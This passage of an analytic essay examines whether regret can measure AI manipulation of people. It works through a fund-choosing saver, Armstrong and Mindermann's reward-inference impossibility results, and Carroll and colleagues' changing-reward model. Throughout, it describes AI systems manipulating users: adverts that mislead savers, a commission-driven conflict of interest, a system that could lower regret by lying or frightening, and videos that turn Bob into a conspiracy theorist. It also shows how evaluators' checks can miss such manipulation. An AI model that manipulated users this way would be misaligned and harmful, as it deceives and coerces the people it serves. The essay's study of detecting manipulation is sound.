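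In *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, Armstrong anticipates an objection of this kind: the AI may only have made the person less rational, without overriding their reward. He replies that behaviour badly suited to the person's own reward is better suited to some other reward, so the AI is in effect forcing the person to maximise that one. But every policy is optimal for some reward function, so the same reply would apply to the misread table, and even to a slip in the saver's own arithmetic. It therefore can't explain what is special about manipulation.

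The threat raises a different problem because it changes what the saver's choices are worth. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A coerced person can still reason well, and the coercer relies on this. If losing the account would cost the saver 20, funds A and B are now worth −10 and −13 to them, and C, at 2, is their best choice. With these values, their regret is 0. The +5 in the table appears only if the evaluator uses the funds' values from before the threat.

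Armstrong and Mindermann intend reward override to cover coercion, so a high score for the threat is correct by their standard. But anyone who wants to protect savers needs to know whether they are being tricked or threatened. Explaining how an advert works may be enough to stop it from tricking a saver, but a saver who gives in to a threat already understands it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an honest mistake can be manipulation because they disagree about the state of mind manipulation requires. If a manipulator must intend to lead the target astray, an adviser with out-of-date fees is wrong but not manipulative. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how. Michael Klenk's account covers people who influence others without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy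 applies these views to an algorithm that tries many versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most. The algorithm has no human intention to mislead, yet it may settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person chose them. On Klenk's view, that algorithm could manipulate a saver while a carefully built adviser with one wrong figure would not, even though the saver who buys C has a regret of 8 in either case.

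Raising someone's regret may even be legitimate. In another example from the encyclopedia, a captured terrorist wants to keep the location of a bomb secret until it explodes, and an interrogator manipulates her into revealing it. Her regret may be very high under her own reward function, but the interrogator's conduct still seems justified. The example shows that regret reflects only one person's interests, though this matters less for adverts because a saver's choice of fund rarely endangers anyone else.

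### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems. They instead characterise it by four features and give reasons for and against including each in a definition. Regret partly captures one of these features, harm, and does not capture the other three.

They find harm difficult to include in a definition of manipulation because people disagree about which changes to a person's beliefs, preferences and behaviour are harmful. Regret has the same difficulty, but its value judgement is explicit in the presumed reward, so others can dispute it. One definition they discuss, devised for language agents, breaks harm into bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions. Regret could measure the repercussions but not the other two.

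An AI system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Such an incentive can't affect the saver's regret, which would be the same whether or not the system earned a commission on fund C. Leaving incentives out of a definition of manipulation may be reasonable, because an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues point out. A system with random settings has a very small chance of behaving manipulatively without having learned to, and a system with an incentive might never act on it. But they expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so an engineer trying to prevent manipulation would want to know about incentives.

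A system has *intent*, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They describe a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner which, roughly, counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could expect none of them to serve its own objective better. If we replace the saver's reward in equation 1 with the AI's objective, the last condition requires the action to have zero regret from the AI's point of view.

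An evaluator could therefore calculate regret twice, once under the system's own objective and once under the user's reward. Suppose a system earns a commission of 5 on fund C and 1 on either of the others. Measured against the ideal, its successful advert for C has a regret of 0 under the commission and 8 under the saver's reward, which suggests a conflict of interest. If the system were instead trying to serve the saver but had used the wrong fees, its recommendation would have a high regret under both once the evaluator put in the correct fees, which would suggest a mistake. But the evaluator needs to know the AI's objective and its model of the world, and Carroll and colleagues note that the world model is often hard to access, as with language models.

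*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They class influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and as coercion if the person knows but does not assent. Experimenters have used similar definitions. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, whether or not this causes harm. Regret does not depend on awareness. If an advert carried a notice explaining its techniques and the saver still bought C, their regret would be the same as without the notice.

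Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but they see a "deeper, more insidious harm" in the way it challenges people's autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily notice. This definition fits the lie about fund A better than regret does. However, it does not easily cover nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as commonly counted as manipulation even though their targets can hardly fail to notice them. Regret can be measured in these cases as in any other. For example, a saver whose adviser nags them into buying C has a regret of 8.

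Robert Noggle's Mistake Account is probably the closest to regret. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, or a choice against the person's own better judgement. Regret also concerns mistakes, but it measures how much worse off they leave the person. The lie about fund A works through a false belief that costs the saver nothing, while the accurate table leads to a costly mistake but doesn't depend on a mistake for its effect. Anne Barnhill's definition is closer to regret in this respect, because it requires the target to fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their self-interest. On that definition, the lie about fund A may not count as manipulation, and its low regret would be less of a problem for regret as a measure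 of manipulation.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any such list of conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, including exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. If Cohen is right, the failure to define manipulation is not specific to regret, and regret could still be evidence of one feature in the cluster.

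### Regret as a measure of harm or a screening test

Evaluators might therefore use regret more modestly, to measure the harm an AI does or to identify cases that deserve investigation. Armstrong says that his model describes what it means for an AI to override someone's preferences, but cannot be used to conclude that this is happening.

Regret handles most of the counterexamples well as a measure of harm. The misread table, the threat and the out-of-date fees each left the saver 5 worse off, and the lie about fund A left them 3 better off, so the scores correctly reflect the effects on their welfare. But regret then adds very little. With the funds held fixed, the change in regret is just the value the saver lost compared with inaction, which is an ordinary counterfactual measure of harm that an evaluator could calculate without referring to the best policy. This measure also omits the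 harm to autonomy that Susser and colleagues consider deeper.

The case for using regret as a screening test is stronger. A regulator could look for adverts that raise buyers' regret and then investigate how they work. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation, as long as one watches for cases in which relying on it backfires. Each proxy can identify a case that the other misses, since covertness can identify the lie about fund A and regret can identify the nagging.

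Some false alarms are acceptable in a screening test, since an investigator can discover that savers had misread a table. Missed cases are more serious because nobody investigates them. They can arise because experiments usually measure averages, which can hide harm to some savers. Suppose that equal numbers of savers who would otherwise have bought A, B and C see the original advert for fund B. Their regret changes by +3, 0 and −5 respectively, an average of about −0.7, so a regulator looking only at the average would pass the advert, however it worked. Asking savers beforehand which fund they planned to buy, and analysing the groups separately, would reveal the loss to those who planned to buy A.

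Regret would be a much worse guide to manipulation if developers trained their systems to reduce it. A system can lower a saver's regret by tutoring them, but also by lying to them or frightening them into the right fund, and a training objective based only on regret does not favor tutoring over the other methods. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems trained on proxies for what users want. A developer who trained on regret would need separate restrictions on the system's methods, based on some other account of manipulation.

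An investigator who has found a suspicious advert also needs such an account. Alan Strudler's partial characterisation of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as changing someone's behaviour by a means that would not have worked had they known about it. This suggests a test. Investigators could show the advert to new savers, with an explanation of how it works. If these savers went back to buying B, the advert had probably depended on people not understanding it. If they still bought C, hidden influence would be less likely, although the advert might still be manipulative in the way that nagging is. An explanation would also correct an innocent misreading, so the investigators would still have to find out whether the system had chosen the advert because people misread it.

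## Inferring the reward from behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator knows what funds A, B and C are worth to the saver. An evaluator who doesn't know this could try to infer it from what savers buy. Economists infer "revealed preferences" from purchases, and computer scientists use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer reward functions from behaviour. Both methods have to assume something about how good people are at getting what they want. If the evaluator assumes that people always choose well, then a saver who buys fund C must value C most, and every purchase has a regret of 0. A measure of regret therefore has to allow for mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the evaluator puts no limits on the kinds of mistakes people can make, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

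### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their argument uses the pair $(p, R)$, in which the planner $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into a policy. To favour the evaluator, they assume the evaluator knows the saver's whole policy $\pi$, including what the saver would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would teach the evaluator nothing. The evaluator only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

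By Theorem 1, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes $p$ to be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also includes a converse, true by definition, that any planner that can output $\pi$ does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward and restricts the planner very little.

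The problem also arises without an absurd planner like the one in that proof. Suppose a second evaluator assumes that funds A, B and C are worth 2, 7 and 10 to the saver, instead of 10, 7 and 2.

| What the AI does | Fund the saver buys | Regret if the funds are worth 10, 7 and 2 | Regret if the funds are worth 2, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 3 | 3 |
| Advert for C | C | 8 | 0 |
| Tutor | A | 0 | 8 |

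The first evaluator concludes that tutoring helps the saver and the advert misleads them, while the second concludes that the advert helps and tutoring confuses them. Both describe a fallible person who responds to outside influence, and both predict every purchase correctly. Using inaction as the baseline does not remove the disagreement, because the advert's effect on regret is +5 for the first evaluator and −3 for the second, while the tutor's is −3 for the first and +5 for the second.

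An AI trying to serve the saver could not solve this problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the AI follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret. Turner's result about changing a reward function's sign gives a short proof, because it implies that a policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$. If $R$ is the reward function for which this gap is widest, the sum is the largest possible regret, so one of the two regrets must be at least half of it.

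### Three explanations that explain nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *degenerate* if it reproduces the behaviour but we can't learn anything sensible about the person from it. They give three examples, all of which work for any policy $\pi$.

| Planner | Reward function | Regret of $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | 0 |
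| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | 1 per step |

In the third pair, the best policy avoids everything the person does and collects 0 at each step, while the person collects −1. The regret per step is therefore $0 - (-1) = 1$, assuming there is always something else to do. A footnote gives this as −1, but that must be a slip, since the paper defines regret as the best value minus the value of the policy, which can't be negative.

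A saver who makes a single purchase acts optimally under the first two pairs, with a regret of 0 for each, but under the third has a regret of 1, the worst its reward function allows.

Comparing with inaction doesn't help either. The saver's policy includes buying fund B without the advert and fund C with it, so the greedy pair's reward function gives 1 to each purchase, and the regret is 0 in both situations. Under the anti-greedy pair, the regret is 1 in both situations. All three pairs therefore imply that the advert did the saver no harm, and they would imply the same about any other advert or about brain surgery.

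### Why simple explanations don't help

Nobody would seriously propose the anti-greedy saver. When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that this principle would rule out the degenerate pairs and leave something like the truth.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour. A program for that pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, because it can apply $p$ to $R$. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and attaching a reward of 0. Write $p_\pi$ for that planner, $K$ for complexity and $c$ for the total length of the additions.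 Then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c.$$

The same reasoning works for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within $c$ of the simplest explanation available (Proposition 7).

Proposition 8 is more damaging to the measurement of regret. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then does what $p$ would do. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits the behaviour whenever $(p, R)$ does. Converting either pair into the other takes only two changes of sign, so they are about equally complex. A preference for simplicity can't distinguish a saver who wants good returns and makes some mistakes from one who wants bad returns and makes the opposite mistakes.

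Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). Neither proposition proves this. Their argument is that a sensible planner has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner must reproduce the size of this bias, not just record that it exists, and must account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

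They also argue that this detail goes beyond what the policy contains, since people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions. A sensible pair would thus include information about whoever distinguished what the person wants from the mistakes they make. Finally, they argue that thinkers have looked for a simple way to make this distinction for thousands of years without finding one, though they accept that this is not a proof.

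A critic could object that the same reasoning would count against looking for laws of physics. We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a short program can turn that split into a degenerate one, with a single "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still look for laws. The parallel seems fair, and it may be a reason to doubt Conjecture 9, because the true account of a person could turn out to be the shortest way to produce their behaviour. But even then the degenerate pairs would be at most slightly longer and Proposition 8 would still apply, and being unable to distinguish $R$ from $-R$ is enough to leave an evaluator without a usable measure of regret.

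The results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which operations like changing a sign or applying a planner to a reward have short programs. They acknowledge that deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

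In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because a wrong theory eventually makes wrong predictions. Here every compatible pair makes the same predictions, so no amount of data can correct a bad choice. To choose a language that favours the sensible pair, a designer would need to know which pair that is.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones might count against the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every possible action, but the indifferent planner ignores its reward and runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward also favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is 0, while limiting only that of the planner favours the greedy pair. If the planner and the reward had to be about equally complex, a new degenerate pair could use the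 indifferent solution in some states and the greedy solution in others.

### Three readings of an overridden saver

The same ambiguity affects Armstrong and Mindermann's own model of reward override. Suppose a saver would buy fund A if left alone, but buys fund C after the advert. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners, one that is always rational and one that ignores the saver's reward once the AI has overridden the saver. They also consider two reward functions, the saver's original one and a "twisted" one that changes after the override to whatever the AI's chosen policy maximises.

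That makes four combinations, three of which fit the behaviour:

- The saver is rational throughout, and the advert changed what they want. They now want fund C and have bought it, so their regret is 0.
- The advert took control of the saver's choices and also changed what they want. By coincidence, the choice it forced on them is the one they now want, and their regret is again 0.
- The advert took control of the saver's choices, and they still want what they wanted before. Their regret is 8.

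The remaining combination, a rational saver with an unchanged reward, wrongly predicts that the saver will buy fund A in both cases.

Under Definition 11, only the third reading counts as an override. The second is hard to believe because of the coincidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable person would consider the twisted reward very unlikely. That judgement is surely right for brain surgery, but it rests on prior beliefs about people, since the saver's behaviour is the same under all three readings. It is also less obvious for an advert, which might really have given the saver a new taste. An evaluator who accepts that must decide whether to count the old reward or the new one.

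### How much an error in the reward matters

An evaluator with another source of information about the reward may still get it slightly wrong, but small errors in the reward have limited effects on regret.

Let $\gamma$ be the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of $\gamma^t$ times the reward at step $t$. Suppose the presumed reward $\hat R$ differs from the true reward $R$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Replacing one with the other changes the contribution of step $t$ by at most $\gamma^t \varepsilon$, so for any policy

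$$\left|V_{\hat R}^{\pi} - V_{R}^{\pi}\right| \;\leq\; \varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The best attainable value can't move any further than this. The policy that is best under $R$ is still worth at least $V_R^* - \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under $\hat R$, so $V_{\hat R}^*$ is at least that high, and exchanging the two reward functions gives the same limit in the other direction. Regret is the difference between the best value and the policy's value, and each has moved by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

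$$\left|\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \hat R) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\right| \;\leq\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a saver who makes one decision, the sum has only its first term, so the limit is $2\varepsilon$. If every fund's worth is uncertain by 1, fund A might be worth 11 and fund B 6, and the regret of buying B would be 5 instead of 3. If a regulator counts a regret above 5 as high, the advert for C, with its regret of 8, stays above that threshold as long as the errors are smaller than 1.5. The limit is much looser over many decisions because the same small error can recur at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is $200\varepsilon$.

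The same error limit applies to the change in regret from inaction if the AI leaves the funds alone, since that change is also a difference between two values. The advert's +5 therefore stays positive as long as the error in each value is below 2.5.

None of this helps with the reversed values, where the errors for A and C are 8 and the limit is 16. The limit also applies to raw regret, not to proportional regret, which divides raw regret by the gap between the best and worst policies. When that gap is small, a small error can completely reverse the result. For example, if the funds are worth 0.10, 0.07 and 0.02, reversing them involves errors of only 0.08 and lowers the advert's raw regret by only 0.08, but its proportional regret still falls from 100% to 0%.

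Some changes to the reward, including large ones, leave every policy's regret exactly as it was. Adding 5 to the worth of every fund is the simplest. A more general version, *potential shaping*, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The person gives back on leaving a state what they gained on entering it, so when we add up the discounted rewards, all the new terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so regret doesn't change. We can also move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. For example, a fund that is certain to be worth 10 could instead be worth 20 or 0 with equal probability.

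Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these two changes and multiplication by a positive number are the only ones that keep all policies in the same order. Multiplication changes the units of regret but not proportional regret. An evaluator therefore only needs to find a reward function that differs from the true one by at most these three changes.

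### Assuming a particular pattern of mistakes

Theorem 1 applies to an evaluator who considers any planner. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner. Skalse and Abate work out how much behaviour can reveal about the reward under that assumption, and find that it depends a great deal on the planner.

If the evaluator assumes that the person acts optimally, behaviour reveals only which actions are best. A saver who always buys fund A might value funds A, B and C at 10, 7 and 2, or at 10, 2 and 7. These two reward functions have the same best policy, but the regret of buying B is 3 under the first and 8 under the second. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity always exists, except when there is one state and two actions.

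People who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than people who don't. The usual model of a fallible person is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Here $Q$ is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the usual worths, savers buy A about 81% of the time, B 18% and C 1%. An evaluator who knows $\beta$ can calculate from these frequencies that A is worth 3 more than B and 8 more than C, which is enough to calculate regret. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and the redistribution of reward between outcomes, neither of which affects regret. An evaluator who assumes the wrong $\beta$ gets the scale of the reward wrong, but still calculates proportional regret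 correctly.

This result is encouraging, but it holds only if people make mistakes in this way. Suppose the evaluator collects data only from savers who have seen the advert, and 81% buy C, 18% buy B and 1% buy A. The calculation now gives worths of 2, 7 and 10 for A, B and C, up to a constant. Because the advert changed what savers buy, the evaluator infers the reversed reward and will conclude that the advert did no harm.

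Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model, even when it is wrong about how people behave, still identifies the best policy as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if nothing except $\beta$ is wrong. They also show that a model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

All the standard models are also sensitive to errors in the discount factor. Suppose a saver discounts with $\gamma_1$ and the evaluator assumes $\gamma_2$. Potential shaping with $\gamma_1$ doesn't affect what the saver does, so the evaluator can't detect it. But when the evaluator calculates values with $\gamma_2$, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and they leave an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$, which outweighs the real reward if $\Phi$ is large enough. Skalse and Abate show that any difference between the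 discount factors, however small, can therefore cause a large error, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

The same is true of errors about the transition rule, and of attempts to use a reward inferred in one environment to judge behaviour in another. If no fund has ever frozen withdrawals, past purchases can't show how much savers would mind. An evaluator who inferred savers' reward from the old market could be badly wrong when using it to judge an AI that had introduced such funds. Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the environments' transition rules differ in the right way, the inferred reward will transfer to new ones. Observing more environments doesn't help with unknown irrationality, though, because the planner in the proof of Theorem 1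 can fit a person's behaviour in every environment at once.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary errors may be much smaller. For example, Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, but they note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. A saver who barely cares which fund they own will buy all three about equally often, so a few stray purchases could reverse the inferred ranking, but most savers probably care more than that.

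Real people, however, differ from the standard models in known ways. They seem to discount *hyperbolically*, so a one-day delay matters much more if it begins today than if it begins in a year. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such people generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify even the best policy. Asking people to compare options doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) found that even infinite data of several kinds, including comparisons, can be consistent with more than one reward function.

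False beliefs add further ambiguity. A saver might buy fund B because they prefer it, or because they wrongly believe that fund A has higher fees. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can identify an agent's model of the world, which includes its rewards and its beliefs about cause and effect. It treats this model too as only partly identifiable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose beliefs are still changing. Most earlier methods assume that a person's policy stays fixed, which poorly describes a saver who is learning how funds work.

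*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an observer can confuse people's beliefs with their circumstances. Its simulated users choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and learn from the results, but some of them misperceive what happened. A saver with a similar bias might see 90% of a fund's good months as good, but also see 30% of its bad months as good. If half of the fund's months are good, this saver perceives $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ of them as good, and will behave exactly like an unbiased saver whose fund has good months 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which saver they are watching. An evaluator who also knew the fund's real returns would be better able to tell.

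They then show that an active test can detect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to dismiss failures of an option one already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The test can fail to detect the saver's kind of misperception, which doesn't depend on prior beliefs. For example, a user who misses some successes but sees every failure correctly will react to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. The test also distinguishes between only two models, which the observer must specify beforehand, and few regulators would be willing to wipe out savers' returns to run it.

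Better models of bias are still useful. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence from Chan and colleagues that modelling people's systematic irrationality can lead to better inferences than assuming they are rational. Its own method adjusts $\beta$ for each response instead of for a whole situation, so it can give less weight to a biased answer without discarding the answers of people who avoided the bias. Applied to the advert, this would mean trusting a purchase of fund C less than a purchase of fund A, which requires the evaluator to have already decided that C is the mistake.

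### Evidence beyond choices

Armstrong and Mindermann call a decision of this kind a *normative assumption* about the reward or the planner, one that can't be learned from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, even though Theorem 1 applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many normative assumptions, and suggest looking for a small set that would let an algorithm infer the rest.

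One way to infer a person's reward function is to examine the process that produces their choices. Their example is a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand of Bob's could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have that hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have it. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and Alice is being sensible in both cases.

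Suppose that Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the code can see which version is designed to win money, even when both versions call. This works only if the variables are named accurately. For a human Alice, the evaluator would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain, which is much harder.

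In practice we would watch Alice in other games, especially ones where she knew Bob's hand. If she folded every time she knew she would lose, most people would conclude that she wanted the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because we already assume so much about other people. For example, we assume that Alice knows which hand wins and isn't trying to lose money by some method she has misunderstood.

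Evaluators can also ask people what they prefer. Knox and colleagues prove that if stated preferences follow their regret model, an unlimited number of them identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model, which assumes preferences depend on the reward collected, doesn't guarantee this. But a reward function can have the right best policies and still give the wrong regret, as the saver who always buys A shows.

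Knox and colleagues' follow-up paper has a more useful result for this purpose. It shows that if people's preferences follow regret but an algorithm assumes they follow reward, the algorithm learns the negative of each action's regret and treats it as a reward. If the algorithm learns these values perfectly, the mistaken assumption doesn't change any policy's regret, because the values differ from the true reward only by potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes. Real algorithms learn them imperfectly, and the errors can change which policies look best.

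Statements are behaviour too, so an evaluator needs a planner for how people answer questions. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design can affect those answers. Still, most people would probably accept that a saver who says "I want the best return after fees", before any AI has spoken to them, is usually telling the truth. If the evaluator can check the fees and forecast the returns, the saver's statement is enough to favour worths of 10, 7 and 2 over 2, 7 and 10.

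An evaluator could instead assume that savers choose better after tutoring than after an advert, and infer the reward from what the tutored savers buy. This also recovers the right order for the funds. But the evaluator has then already decided that tutoring was the legitimate influence, so the regret they calculate isn't independent evidence that it was.

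## Choosing a reward when preferences change

Suppose an evaluator could solve all of these problems, and knew what a saver wants now and what they would want after anything an AI might do to them. The evaluator would still have to choose which reward to use. If an advert really does give the saver a taste for fund C, buying that fund has a regret of 8 under the old reward and 0 under the new one.

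Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this choice. (Carroll also led the separate team that listed the four features of manipulation.) They call it a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world outside the person, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state, $\theta$, is everything about the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes at a given time, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change both what happens to the person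 and how they judge it.

Each reward function evaluates every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in another cognitive state. This is realistic because a sober person can have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk.

The process runs for a fixed number of steps, $H$, and each cognitive state gives every AI policy its own regret. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy has zero regret under all the cognitive states that the AI could bring about:

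$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ there is some } \theta \in \Theta \text{ with } \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R_\theta) > 0$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that the ambiguity remains even if we treat the cognitive state as part of the state of the world and write one large reward function that depends on it. Such a function either judges each step by the person's outlook at that moment, which is only one of several options, or leaves the choice open. Choosing a rule for scoring whole histories resolves the ambiguity. They prove that any such rule turns the model back into an ordinary Markov decision process, as long as the state records the history, and regret can then be calculated as before.

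### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing at each step. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Bob has a different reward function under each outlook, and the two disagree completely about what the system should do.

| | System does nothing | System shows the videos |
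|---|---|---|
| Bob's original reward | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered reward | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the system shows him the videos at each of three steps. Regret here means the AI's regret, as in equation 1.

- Under his original reward, the three steps are worth −300. Doing nothing throughout is the best policy and is worth 30, so the regret is 330.
- Under his altered reward, the same three steps are worth 300. No policy does better, so the regret is 0.
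- Under the reward he holds at each moment, the first step is worth −100, because Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, and the other two are worth 100 each. The total is 100, while doing nothing is worth 30 and no other policy beats 100, so the regret is again 0.

The three rewards still give conflicting results when the baseline is inaction. The videos leave Bob 330 worse off under his original reward, but 600 better off under the altered one and 70 better off under the reward of the moment. Dividing the regret by the range between the best and worst policies doesn't resolve the conflict either, since the proportional regret is 100% under the original reward and 0% under the altered one.

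The third result also depends on how many steps the evaluator counts. Over two steps, always showing the videos is worth −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing is worth 20, so always showing the videos has a regret of 20. Adding a third step reduces this regret to zero.

### Five candidates

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a history. One limits how much the AI may influence the person, another limits how far ahead it may look, and a third requires the history to be acceptable under every reward function. The other five differ only in which reward function they apply. In the table, each sum runs over all the steps, and each $R$ applies to the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.

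| Reward | Formula | Regret of always showing Bob the videos | Regret of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 330 | 0 |
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 0 | 70 |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 0 | 270 |
| Natural-evolution | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{inaction})\, R_\theta$ | 330 | 0 |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | 330 or 0 | 0 or 600 |

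**Initial reward.** This approach judges the AI only by what the person wanted at the start, so that it has no reason to change what they want later. It gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but only because he doesn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he were already one when the evaluator measured his reward, the best policy by this measure would be to keep showing him videos, and to convert him again if he somehow recovered his original outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring his reward again from time to time may not help, because once Bob is locked in, he will ask to stay as he is.

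The initial reward can also favour changing the person. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Under his initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step as a poet would be worth −10 under his preferences at that point. This would hold however low that value was.

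Carroll and colleagues adapted the Derek example from a less dramatic one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later lose the desire. He did lose it, though he thought no less of poetry. If early desires keep their force, he has a strong reason to write poems in middle age even though he no longer wants to, which he expects most people to find hard to believe.

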